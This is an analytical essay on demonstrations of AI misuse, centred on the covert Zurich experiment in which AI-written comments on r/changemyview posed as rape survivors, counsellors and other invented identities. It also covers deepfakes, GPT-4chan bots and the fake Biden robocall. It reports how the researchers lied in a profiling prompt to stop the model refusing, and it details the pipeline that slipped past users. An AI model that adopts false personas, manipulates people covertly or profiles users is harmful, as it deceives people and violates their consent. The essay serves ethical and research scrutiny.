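# Demonstrating the Misuse of AI Persuasion, and Whether It Is Justified

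## The argument for demonstrating misuse

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The team posted 1,783 comments, some under invented identities such as a rape victim or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025). Forum members awarded them 137 deltas, the mark a user gives to a comment that changed their view. The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, and after an outcry they decided not to publish.

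The researchers who secretly tested AI-generated comments on Reddit users defended the experiment as a warning. In a reply to the moderators, which appears in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they called the persuasive abilities of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) "already easily accessible to anyone" and wrote that malicious actors could use them for "manipulating elections or inciting hateful speech". By comparison, they considered their own study controlled and low-risk, with potential benefits that "substantially outweigh its risks". In their first note to the moderators, reproduced by the CMV Mod Team (2025) in *META*, they admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments and appealed to the "high societal importance" of the topic.

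An exercise of this sort is a misuse demonstration, in which someone carries out or imitates a harmful use of AI to show that it is possible. Concern about such uses predates today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report that grew out of a 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford, loosely defined malicious use as any practice meant to compromise the security of people, groups or a whole society. Computer security has a respectable version of the demonstration called red-teaming, in which a system's owner has testers attack it as an adversary would so that the owner can fix it. The exercise on r/changemyview targeted other people's judgement without asking their permission.

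The researchers never laid out their defence as a formal argument, but their statements contain the parts of one:

1. The threat is serious. People with bad intentions could use AI to shift opinion on a scale that damages elections or spreads hatred.
2. The existing evidence is too weak to show how large the threat is.
3. A demonstration would supply better evidence.
4. Defenders, such as platforms and lawmakers, would act on that evidence.
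5. The demonstration does less harm than it prevents.

The fifth premise depends on all the others. If defenders learn nothing new from a demonstration, or ignore it, it prevents no harm, so there is no benefit to weigh against its effects on the people in it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Both the threat and the harm depend on the kind of influence at issue. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation skips that process, for instance by deceiving them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, instead use persuasion as an umbrella term for "rational persuasion" and manipulation, and they count exploiting cognitive biases as manipulation, along with deception. Simon's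 narrower usage is easier to keep track of, and the underlying distinction is much the same.

In practice, rational persuasion and manipulation occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Some of the Zurich comments also combined the two. Readers could weigh a comment's argument and reject it, but they had no way to check the author's claim to have survived a rape. That claim was false, because a language model wrote the comment.

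*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) helps show why this matters for the fifth premise by separating process harm from outcome harm. Manipulating someone is a process harm whether or not it works, because it tries to subvert the person's capacity to reason. Outcome harm follows only if the person then believes or does something against their own interest. On this account, a demonstration that manipulates people always harms them, even if it influences none of them. In the opinion that the moderators quoted, the University of Zurich judged the study's risks "minimal" and gave trauma as its example of a risk, which is a judgement about outcomes.

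### Why the researchers did not ask for consent

The team relied mostly on other people's warnings to show that the threat was serious. Its extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, cites experts who fear that malicious actors will use generative AI to produce deceptive content on an unprecedented scale. The team itself meant to contribute better evidence. Earlier studies had already found that LLMs could be as persuasive as people or more so, but in artificial settings, and often with crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay and know that researchers are watching. The team thought those studies lacked ecological validity, the degree to which a study's results hold in everyday conditions. Someone paid to read a chatbot's argument to the end may well respond differently from someone who meets the same argument in a forum thread, takes it for a stranger's opinion and can scroll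 past it.

The team also argued that asking for informed consent would make the experiment less realistic. Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in a study after hearing what it involves and what it risks. "Consent-based experiments lack ecological validity", the researchers wrote in a reply reported by Ho (2025) in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. They argued that such experiments cannot capture how people behave when, like the targets of real propagandists, they don't suspect that anyone is trying to persuade them. So the team ran a covert field experiment, which studies people in their ordinary surroundings who do not know they are taking part.

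Consent has a purpose unrelated to data quality. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told Ho that it "underpins respect for persons", but allowed that research of high social value can sometimes justify deception. Researchers who deceive people are normally expected to debrief them, which means telling them afterwards what the study hid and why. Akbulut and colleagues, who gave an AI model a covert goal and let it talk to recruited participants, debriefed them with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) recounts that the Zurich team asked the moderators for permission to debrief the forum. After more than a month of argument, the moderators told the forum about the experiment themselves and included their complaints.

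The fourth premise concerns what defenders do next. *Can AI Change Your View?* calls on platforms to build detection systems, ways of verifying content and transparency measures. But knowledge about persuasion is dual use, meaning it helps attackers as well as defenders. A chatbot that can talk a voter out of a true belief can also correct a false one. In an experiment that The Atlantic describes, about a quarter of participants who believed in conspiracy theories lost faith in them after three exchanges with an AI. A published demonstration is also dual use, because propagandists can learn from it what works.

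The phrase about accessibility contains a reply to that worry. If anyone can already do this, the demonstration gives attackers no uplift, meaning no ability they didn't already have. The reply is fair, but the more confidently the researchers say that everybody has the capability, the less their experiment can reveal about whether such misuse is possible at all. The experiment's value then has to come from showing how well the misuse works.

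### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions for judging the likelihood of malicious use: first, whether an AI system could serve a given harmful use at all (plausibility); second, how well it would do so (performance); and third, whether anyone uses it that way in the real world (observed use).

A single success is enough to show that misuse is plausible, and success at a task close to the harmful one may be enough too. Testers look for such successes mainly by red-teaming. Failure never fully rules out misuse, because a model that fails today may succeed with a better prompt or an added tool.

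Performance is harder to demonstrate. A bad actor cares about reliability, cost, ease of use and uplift over existing methods, and doing something once provides little evidence about any of these. Goldstein and Sastry recall a June 2023 preprint about students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers and journalists took notice. But the exercise did not test whether the students would have done as well with a search engine, and later studies that did measure uplift found more mixed results. The episode both supports and complicates the fourth premise, because demonstrations do get attention, but sometimes before anyone knows how serious the threat is.

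Investigators have to study observed use by looking at what people actually do, through monitoring by AI companies, journalism, open-source investigation and incident databases. Expectations about how people will misuse a technology often turn out wrong. Goldstein and Sastry note that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

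The Reddit study went beyond plausibility by comparing the success of AI comments with that of human ones in a live forum. Goldstein and Sastry list field experiments among the ways to assess performance. They cite an earlier political one, in which Kreps and Kriner sent AI-written and human-written letters to 7,132 US state legislators and found that the offices answered the AI-written letters only slightly less often. But performance is specific to a task. In its note to the moderators, the Zurich team described the forum as a place "where people ask for arguments against views they hold", and the study measured success at winning deltas from people who had asked for counter-arguments. The defence of the study was about elections and hate, which need separate evidence.

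In an experiment that Simon describes, published in *Nature* in 2025, people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked during election campaigns with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed which candidate people said they preferred, and had a larger effect than traditional video advertisements do. This is enough to show that the misuse of AI persuasion in elections is plausible.

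It doesn't show how well AI persuasion would work in practice, because the researchers supplied the audience. Campaigns and influence operations (organised, usually disguised efforts to shift public opinion) have to find their own. Simon thinks that getting people's attention is the difficult part. Later studies had mixed results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found across 18,978 conversations that AI beat expert persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks it had moved them by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread of answers in a group), compared with 0.36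 for one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no policy question, that is the difference between 1 percentage point and 21. So the Zurich team had good reason to say that the setting matters, although in Kalla's experiment the AI was much less persuasive in the more natural setting.

A further question is whether anyone is swaying elections this way. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong results from studies have not carried over to the real world, where it finds no evidence of AI persuasion. It is hard to say how reassuring that is. Tom Bartlett, who wrote The Atlantic's article, told NPR (2025) that nobody would have known about the Reddit bots either if the researchers had kept quiet.

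The hate example comes from the Reddit study, though the researchers did not intend it. A researcher screened every comment for harm before posting it, but the moderators' list of AI comments includes one that accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes another that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. Widely available models can evidently write such comments, which can then get past a human check and onto a forum with millions of members. The models' ability to write such material was already known, since Goldstein and Sastry cite work on AI-written extremist recruiting material from 2020 and on AI-written hate speech from 2022.

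Hateful writing incites hatred only if readers come to share the hostility or start voicing it themselves. A delta shows only that someone's view changed, and *Can AI Change Your View?* gives success rates for three ways of generating comments but not for hateful comments in particular. The team also did not compare hateful AI comments with the hateful posts that people already write unaided, which is the comparison needed to show uplift. To measure incitement directly, researchers would have to try to incite strangers, and Goldstein and Sastry hold that some malicious uses are not ethical to test on the public. The bots on r/changemyview belonged to a university, so they are not evidence that hate groups run bots of their own. Platforms, journalists and investigators would have to watch hate groups to find that out.

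## The secret AI experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

The Zurich team's evidence about AI persuasion consists of how often AI and human comments won deltas. Outsiders know these figures mainly from *Can AI Change Your View?*, the extended abstract that the team wrote while its accounts were still posting.

### How the accounts worked

The team ran semi-automated accounts that passed for ordinary Reddit users. Each new post on the forum went through a fixed series of steps.

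The software first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, search the web to check whether someone could answer the post with knowledge from before 2024. The team skipped posts about later events because the training data of at least one of the models that wrote the replies ended in December 2023.

The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalization condition, they also received a profile of the person who wrote it. In the community-aligned condition, the reply came from a model the team had trained further on old forum comments that had won deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules. The team balanced the three groups by topic and readability so that one condition wouldn't end up by chance with, for example, most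 of the posts about religion.

For personalization, another language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprints the instructions for this model. They list clues, such as mentions of parenting or a first job (for age) and regional slang (for location), and allow the answer "unknown". The team also lied in the instructions, writing that the users "have provided informed consent" and had agreed to donate their data, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. Presumably the team feared that the model would otherwise refuse.

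Next, the models drafted 16 candidate replies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote them in the generic and personalization conditions, while a specially trained version of GPT-4o wrote all of them in the community-aligned condition. Another model compared the drafts two at a time in a knockout tournament. Once a researcher had checked the winning reply, one of the accounts posted it after a random delay of at least 10 minutes, typically around 15.

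According to Ho, the researchers told the forum that they had launched 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. The owner of a shadow-banned account can still post, but nobody else sees the posts. The remaining 13 accounts made about 10 to 15 posts a day, which the researchers considered negligible on a forum that gets about 7,000 a day.

The team reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and took this as a hint that networks of AI bots could blend into online communities. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the platform had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them. Members of the forum may also have kept suspicions to themselves. When the CMV Mod Team announced the experiment,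 they explained that the forum's Rule 3 did not stop anyone from discussing the fake accounts named in the announcement, apparently because they expected members to think it did.

### The results

The team reported the share of comments in each condition that won a delta. Each figure below is followed by a 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of underlying rates that fits the data reasonably well. The last two columns show where the AI would have ranked among individual human commenters.

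| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | – | – |

Regular users here are people who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. Experts are regular users who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

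By these figures, the AI did three to six times as well as people. Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the study, made no measurable difference. If the three groups were about the same size, each had about 159 posts. Personalized replies would then have earned about 29 deltas and generic replies about 27, a difference that could easily be luck.

The community-aligned replies did only about half as well as the others, although the team had trained the model that wrote them on winning comments. The moderators complained that the team's use of several models made the findings harder to interpret, and this complaint has merit. The generic replies came from a mixture of three models and the community-aligned ones from a single model, so either the extra training or the choice of model could explain the gap.

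The team also wrote that the AI's rank was "critically approaching thresholds" that experts associate with existential risks from AI. A high rank among commenters on one debate forum is weak evidence for that claim.

### The deleted posts

The AI commented on 1,061 posts during the period the abstract covers, but the rates are based on only 478 of them. The team excluded the other 583 (55 percent) because they had since been deleted.

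This could bias the result, because the deletions came after the AI had commented. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would come disproportionately from people open to persuasion, and the AI would look more persuasive than it was. The bias could also run the other way if some people changed their minds and deleted posts that now embarrassed them.

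The published figures are enough to work out a worst case. Assume that the three groups were equal in size, and that not one of the deleted posts gave the AI a delta:

- The average rate across the three conditions is (0.180 + 0.168 + 0.090) / 3 = 0.146.
- Applied to 478 posts, that makes about 70 deltas.
- Spread over all 1,061 posts, 70 deltas is a rate of 0.066.

In the worst case, the overall rate falls from nearly 15 percent to between 6 and 7 percent, still more than twice the human baseline of 2.7 percent. By condition, personalization falls to about 8 percent, generic to just under 8, and community-aligned to about 4. With so few deltas, the interval for the community-aligned condition would run from roughly 2 to 7 percent. That range includes the baseline, so there would be no clear evidence that the community-aligned replies did better than people.

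Over the whole experiment, the AI earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a similar rate of 7.7 percent. If the 1,783 comments include some that Reddit had hidden, the AI's rate was a little higher for the comments people could see.

The worst case is probably too harsh, because human commenters must also have lost deltas when people deleted posts. If the team calculated the baseline from surviving posts, a fair comparison would lower both rates. The deletions make the size of the AI's advantage very uncertain, but they can't easily explain the whole advantage.

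### The comparison with people

The AI's rate describes the best of its 16 drafts, as chosen by a judge, while the human baseline includes every direct reply to a post, from careful essays to hasty comments. A closer human equivalent would be 16 people who each draft a reply, with an editor who posts only the best. A propagandist could generate and rank 16 drafts as easily as the researchers did, so the AI's rate is a reasonable measure of what such a system can do, but it is weak evidence about whether a language model argues better than a person who is trying hard.

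The ranking against individual users partly addresses this, since people who had earned 30 deltas presumably do try hard. The personalized replies still did better than 98 percent of them.

A subtler problem is that the baseline pools all the human replies on the forum, so busy discussions count for more than quiet ones. Suppose one discussion has 5 replies and another has 95, and each poster awards a single delta. Two of the 100 replies win one, so the baseline is 2 percent. Someone of average ability who wrote one reply in each discussion would have a 1 in 5 chance in the quiet one and a 1 in 95 chance in the busy one. Their average chance would still be about 10.5 percent, roughly five times the baseline.

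The AI accounts did spread out their comments in this way. The 1,532 comments that moderators later released appeared in 1,515 discussions. Measuring how much this inflated the AI's advantage would require comparing its replies with human replies in the same discussions. The ranking against individuals again helps, because people also spread their comments around, although they may be drawn to busy discussions, where deltas are harder to win.

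Some of the team's choices favoured the human commenters. The team credited a human reply with a delta if the poster awarded one at any point in the exchange that followed, so people had several chances to make their case, while the AI usually commented only once. The team also checked whether the AI had gained by replying quickly, and found that its advantage remained after accounting for how soon each comment appeared.

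### What a delta measures

The posters had asked for counter-arguments, and the forum's rules require every direct reply to dispute some part of the post. These posters are probably easier to persuade than voters who do not want to reconsider their views.

A delta can also mark a small change of view. In one exchange that the team reproduced, a poster argued for paying teachers more if they teach subjects with a staff shortage. One reply was that this would breed resentment among colleagues. The poster thanked its author for raising factors they had "previously ignored" and gave a delta, but may well have kept most of their original view.

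The team did not follow up with these people, so the study has no evidence on whether their new opinions lasted or affected what they did. The team also couldn't measure the effect on other readers, since its rates are based on deltas from the person who started each discussion. As some forum members pointed out after the announcement, it could not be sure that everyone the AI argued with was human.

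Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the study's scientific quality "more than dubious" in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. That seems too severe, because the random assignment was sound and the AI's advantage over the baseline is large enough to hold despite the loss of more than half the posts. But a count of deltas can't support the team's claim that its result surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness.

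### False identities in the comments

Another weakness of the headline rates is that many of the AI's comments relied on invented life stories, and the team did not separate the effect of these lies from the effect of the arguments. It is therefore unclear from the rates whether the study was about persuasion or manipulation.

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI's comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts, using the language model Llama 3.3 70B to label each one. The model labelled 657 comments (42.9 percent) as containing a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or having survived abuse. These claims were necessarily false because an AI wrote them. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels themselves and found no systematic errors.

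Some of the false identities made the comments seem more authoritative. One account wrote as a former surrogate mother to oppose a ban on paid surrogacy, according to The Decoder, and others posed as doctors, lawyers and military veterans. 404 Media quotes a comment whose supposed author worked at a domestic violence shelter and had "seen firsthand" how talk of men versus women hurt vulnerable people. The moderators found another written as if by a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse.

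Invented identities appear in 42.9 percent of the released comments. If the comments divide evenly among the three conditions, these identities can't all have come from the personalization condition, although The Decoder suggests they did. It seems that the models adopted personas even when they had no information about the poster. The team can't have overlooked this, since whoever checked the comments would have come across hundreds of these claims.

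Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46.1 percent of comments targeted the reader's identity, and 67.2 percent either did this or claimed an identity for the author. These figures need more careful interpretation. Targeting was meant to cover references to characteristics of the person addressed, but the published examples include comments that merely mention teenagers or American tourists. The 46.1 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that the AI exploited someone's personal profile in nearly half of its comments.

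The analysis also found that 93.3 percent of the comments expressed disagreement and 74.8 percent referred to outside sources, such as laws or research. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with human comments on the forum, which earlier work found to be less adversarial and less likely to cite authorities. The disagreement is unsurprising, because the forum's rules require it in every direct reply. The citations are more interesting, but the human figures come from other studies of other discussions, and Jaidka and Ahmed say a comparison within the same discussions still needs to be done.

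They also looked for appeals to mental shortcuts. The most common was the availability heuristic, which appeared in 43.8 percent of comments. In these appeals, a vivid case stands in for evidence of how often something happens. Inventing a personal story is an easy way to supply such a case.

The released comments are not labeled by experimental condition, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which kinds of comment won deltas, so we don't know whether the false identities made the AI more persuasive. For anyone worried about manipulation, this is the most useful thing the experiment could have measured. The team could have done so by forbidding invented identities in a random half of the comments.

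### From ethics review to withdrawal

The experiment began as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse", and was the only one that involved chatbots in online forums. The researchers submitted the project to the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, Research Live reports.

The committee considered that study "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers then secretly broke the forum's rules. They later said the committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why they ignored the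 platform's rules. In their abstract, they say the committee approved the study but don't mention its advice.

The researchers also changed the design. According to the moderators, the committee had reviewed a plan for "values based arguments", and the team switched to personalized and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again. The researchers had cited a provision for group applications, which lets a team submit several studies together before settling the details of each. When describing their privacy safeguards, they said that personalization used only broad demographic traits. The Decoder found that this did not fully match their preregistered plan, which included instructions for the AI to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive.

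It is not entirely clear whose study it was by then. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, and that no Zurich researchers or students worked on it while it ran. The university therefore held the researchers responsible. But they had presented themselves to the forum as a University of Zurich team with an approval number from its ethics committee.

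According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the researchers first wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025. The moderators responded by complaining to the university. They wanted it to advise against publication, review how the study had been approved, apologise publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission before such experiments. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator said they were happy to give researchers data and help, especially those who asked first. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

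The university replied that it had investigated and that the committee had formally warned the principal investigator. It had no power to block publication and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators disagreed, and on April 26 they told the forum what had happened.

Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He wrote that Reddit had banned all the accounts and was contacting the university and the researchers with "formal legal demands", but he did not specify the demands. Within days the university announced that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish, and by April 30 the researchers had closed public access to their draft.

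The researchers at first insisted that the study justified breaking the rules, but later offered the forum a "full and deeply felt apology" in a statement quoted by Research Live. They said they had acted in good faith, regretted the discomfort the study may have caused, and had permanently stopped using the data.

### What has happened since

The legal and official proceedings have produced few public results. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo in 2025 that her office had not opened a formal investigation. She was concerned that the profiling of Reddit users might have broken data protection law, but she first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers were responsible. The university was conducting an internal investigation at the time. Neither the commissioner nor the university appears to have announced a result since, and there is no sign of a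 lawsuit or settlement with Reddit. Jaidka and Ahmed's 2026 account mentions no sanction beyond the warning and the account bans.

Reddit told Research Live that it had refined its automated tools for detecting such accounts. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that by late May 2025 Reddit was also doing more to verify that users are human.

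The ethics committee had promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before experiments on them. Its guidance for applicants from that September, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), has no rule about consulting such communities, though the committee may ask researchers to do so case by case. The guidance still allows group applications that cover studies not yet fully planned, for up to four years. Researchers who change their plans must apply again only if the change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they must check this themselves.

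Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national bioethics commission, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers have to inform participants about risks even when the risks are low. The committee's guidance also requires researchers who deceive people to debrief them as soon as data collection ends, and those who collect data covertly to then get each person's written consent to use it. If the committee applied those rules to a repeat of the Reddit study, the team would have to contact every poster whose reaction it wanted to count.

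## Public demonstrations meant to raise alarm

The Zurich team set out to measure something, whereas other people have staged misuses of AI mainly to get attention, hoping that a vivid example would have more effect than another written warning. Their demonstrations provide little evidence of how persuasive AI is, but are more useful for judging the fourth premise of the argument for demonstrating misuse, that defenders will act on what they learn. They also differ in who bears the harm, because some makers showed their work to people who knew what they were watching, while others tried it on people who did not.

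### Audiences who knew

The best-known early example is a video that BuzzFeed and the comedian Jordan Peele released in April 2018. Barack Obama seems to look into the camera and insult Donald Trump. About halfway through, the screen splits and Peele appears beside him, speaking the lines in an imitation of Obama's voice. The video was a deepfake, a fabricated recording of a real person made with AI, and its script urged viewers to be more careful about what they trust online. It lasts little more than a minute, so viewers who saw the reveal were deceived only briefly, if at all. But those who stopped watching earlier could have remained deceived, and anyone could cut the clip after the insult and use it as disinformation.

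CounterCloud, a 2023 system, took existing articles and used OpenAI's models to write many versions of an opposing story. According to IT World Canada's *Researcher build AI propaganda machine to highlight the evils of disinformation*, a cybersecurity professional using the name Nea Paw built it in less than two months and ran it for under $400 a month. Paw's stated goal was to show how AI-driven disinformation could manipulate public opinion. Paw kept the system away from the public, so people heard about the propaganda but were not unknowingly exposed to it. In a later interview, Paw predicted that people would grow resistant to such material, as they have to advertising, and saw more danger in a world where only one country had the technology.

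CounterCloud showed only that one person could automate propaganda cheaply. Keeping its articles private protected readers, but also prevented anyone from finding out whether the articles were persuasive.

Other demonstrations are aimed at lawmakers. The nonprofit CivAI, founded by two software engineers after the release of ChatGPT, shows officials what AI can do with publicly available tools and information about them from the web. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a session for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025 that included simulated scam emails, compromising deepfakes and scandalous fake news stories. One demonstration used invented reports that polling stations had closed because of threats. Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly who had agreed to let CivAI imitate him, called the clones of his voice and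 image "strikingly accurate" and the presentation a "wake-up call".

Nover's *Deepfake recordings make a point in Georgia* describes how Brad Thomas, a Republican state representative, played his colleagues an AI-generated recording to support his bill to ban political deepfakes. In the recording, a state senator and an activist who opposed the bill appeared to endorse it. The recording made Thomas's point well, but it misrepresented the views of two real people.

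Some recent demonstrations have moved beyond persuasion. MIT AI Alignment, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a system that could telephone businesses and government offices and hold conversations in a synthetic voice, as a warning of what attackers might do. In April 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre let members of the US House of Representatives question AI models that lacked their usual safeguards. The session mostly concerned terrorism, according to a Politico report reproduced in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). The researchers had also asked a model that still had its safeguards for help with an attack, and it refused. That comparison shows what safeguards do, but the report mentions no test of how much the models would add to what an attacker could already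 do.

### Audiences who did not know

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a video about a language model he called GPT-4chan. He had trained it on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist, antisemitic and misogynist views are common. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that the training data contained 134.5 million posts from a period of three and a half years. Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posed as people on the board.

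The fullest account is Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy* (2022), an essay for The Gradient. Kilcher's bots wrote more than 30,000 posts over a few days. The Next Web reported that on one of those days they produced over 10 percent of the board's posts. Users were confused at first, then worked out from the frequency of posting that they were dealing with a bot. Kilcher also put the model online, and people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before its host, Hugging Face, blocked access.

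GPT-4chan is a doubtful example of a warning, because Kilcher himself called it a "prank", though some of his defenders on Twitter praised it for raising awareness. Kurenkov looked through the messages on Kilcher's Discord server and found that the project began as an idea for a paper that would use the board as a kind of Turing test (a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human). Kilcher's circle had partly expected the angry reaction from AI ethics researchers, but Kurenkov found no discussion of possible harms in the messages.

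Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Later that month, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning it. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* credits the statement to Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University. Kilcher replied that nobody had documented any harm, and that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language.

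The second part of that reply has some force, since a hateful post adds less to a board already full of them than it would elsewhere. But a tenth of a day's posts is a lot, and people who already hold a hostile view can become surer of it when more people seem to share it. The first part is weak because Kilcher logged the bots' exchanges with users but did not measure anyone's attitudes, so he could not have detected such an effect.

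In the other case, thousands of voters received a robocall on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. The recording, in a voice like Joe Biden's, used his catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged them to save their vote for November, although voting in the primary would not have prevented anyone from voting in November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a New Orleans street magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer sent it to people he considered likely to vote in the Democratic primary. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services in the United States, his contractors placed 9,581 calls that evening. The caller ID showed the household phone number of a local Democrat who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. Engadget's *FCC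 fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* reports that the magician thought Biden's campaign had authorised the work.

Kramer has said ever since that the call was a warning. At his trial, he testified that he worried about the lack of rules for AI in campaigns and had made a New Year's resolution to act. He recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year" (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Associated Press).

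Some of the evidence fits that story. Kramer told investigators that he chose the Democrat whose number he used partly for that person's media contacts, as someone who wanted a scandal might. Other evidence fits it badly. Kramer also said he wanted a local number so that more people would pick up. The recording never disclosed that it was fake, and he stayed anonymous until the magician identified him to NBC News a month later. He had also worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, although NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) notes that the Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

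His motive made no difference to the people who answered the phone. They got the same call that a genuine saboteur would have sent.

### What happened to Kramer

The legal outcomes were mixed. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. The acquittal does not show that the jurors accepted the call as a justified warning, because they could have acquitted him on the defence's other arguments alone. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, and that Kramer had impersonated no candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not entered the race.

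The FCC had already fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for using a false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer said he had acted for a good cause, but the FCC found that he had "acted without remorse" and increased his penalty because his conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful.

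In a separate civil case, the League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters sued him in federal court. All three voters had recognised the call as fake and had voted. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) nonetheless calls them "the victims of an unlawful attempt" to keep them from voting. The attempt was wrong even though it failed, which is close to the distinction Akbulut and colleagues draw between process harm and outcome harm. The League also had to use staff time and money to tell voters that the message was false.

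Kramer never came to court to defend himself, so the court accepted the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and never heard a defence of the call as a warning. In November 2025 the judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from doing anything similar nationwide. Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to the Associated Press report in First Amendment Watch's *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*.

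### Whether defenders act

Kramer's best argument is that the robocall got results. He told CBS New York that he spent $500 and got "$5 million worth of exposure". On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under an existing telephone consumer law, which requires callers to get consent before using them. The rule was still in force in August 2026. That month, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to waive it for political calls to mobile phones before the midterm elections, but a spokesperson said there were "zero plans" to act on the request.

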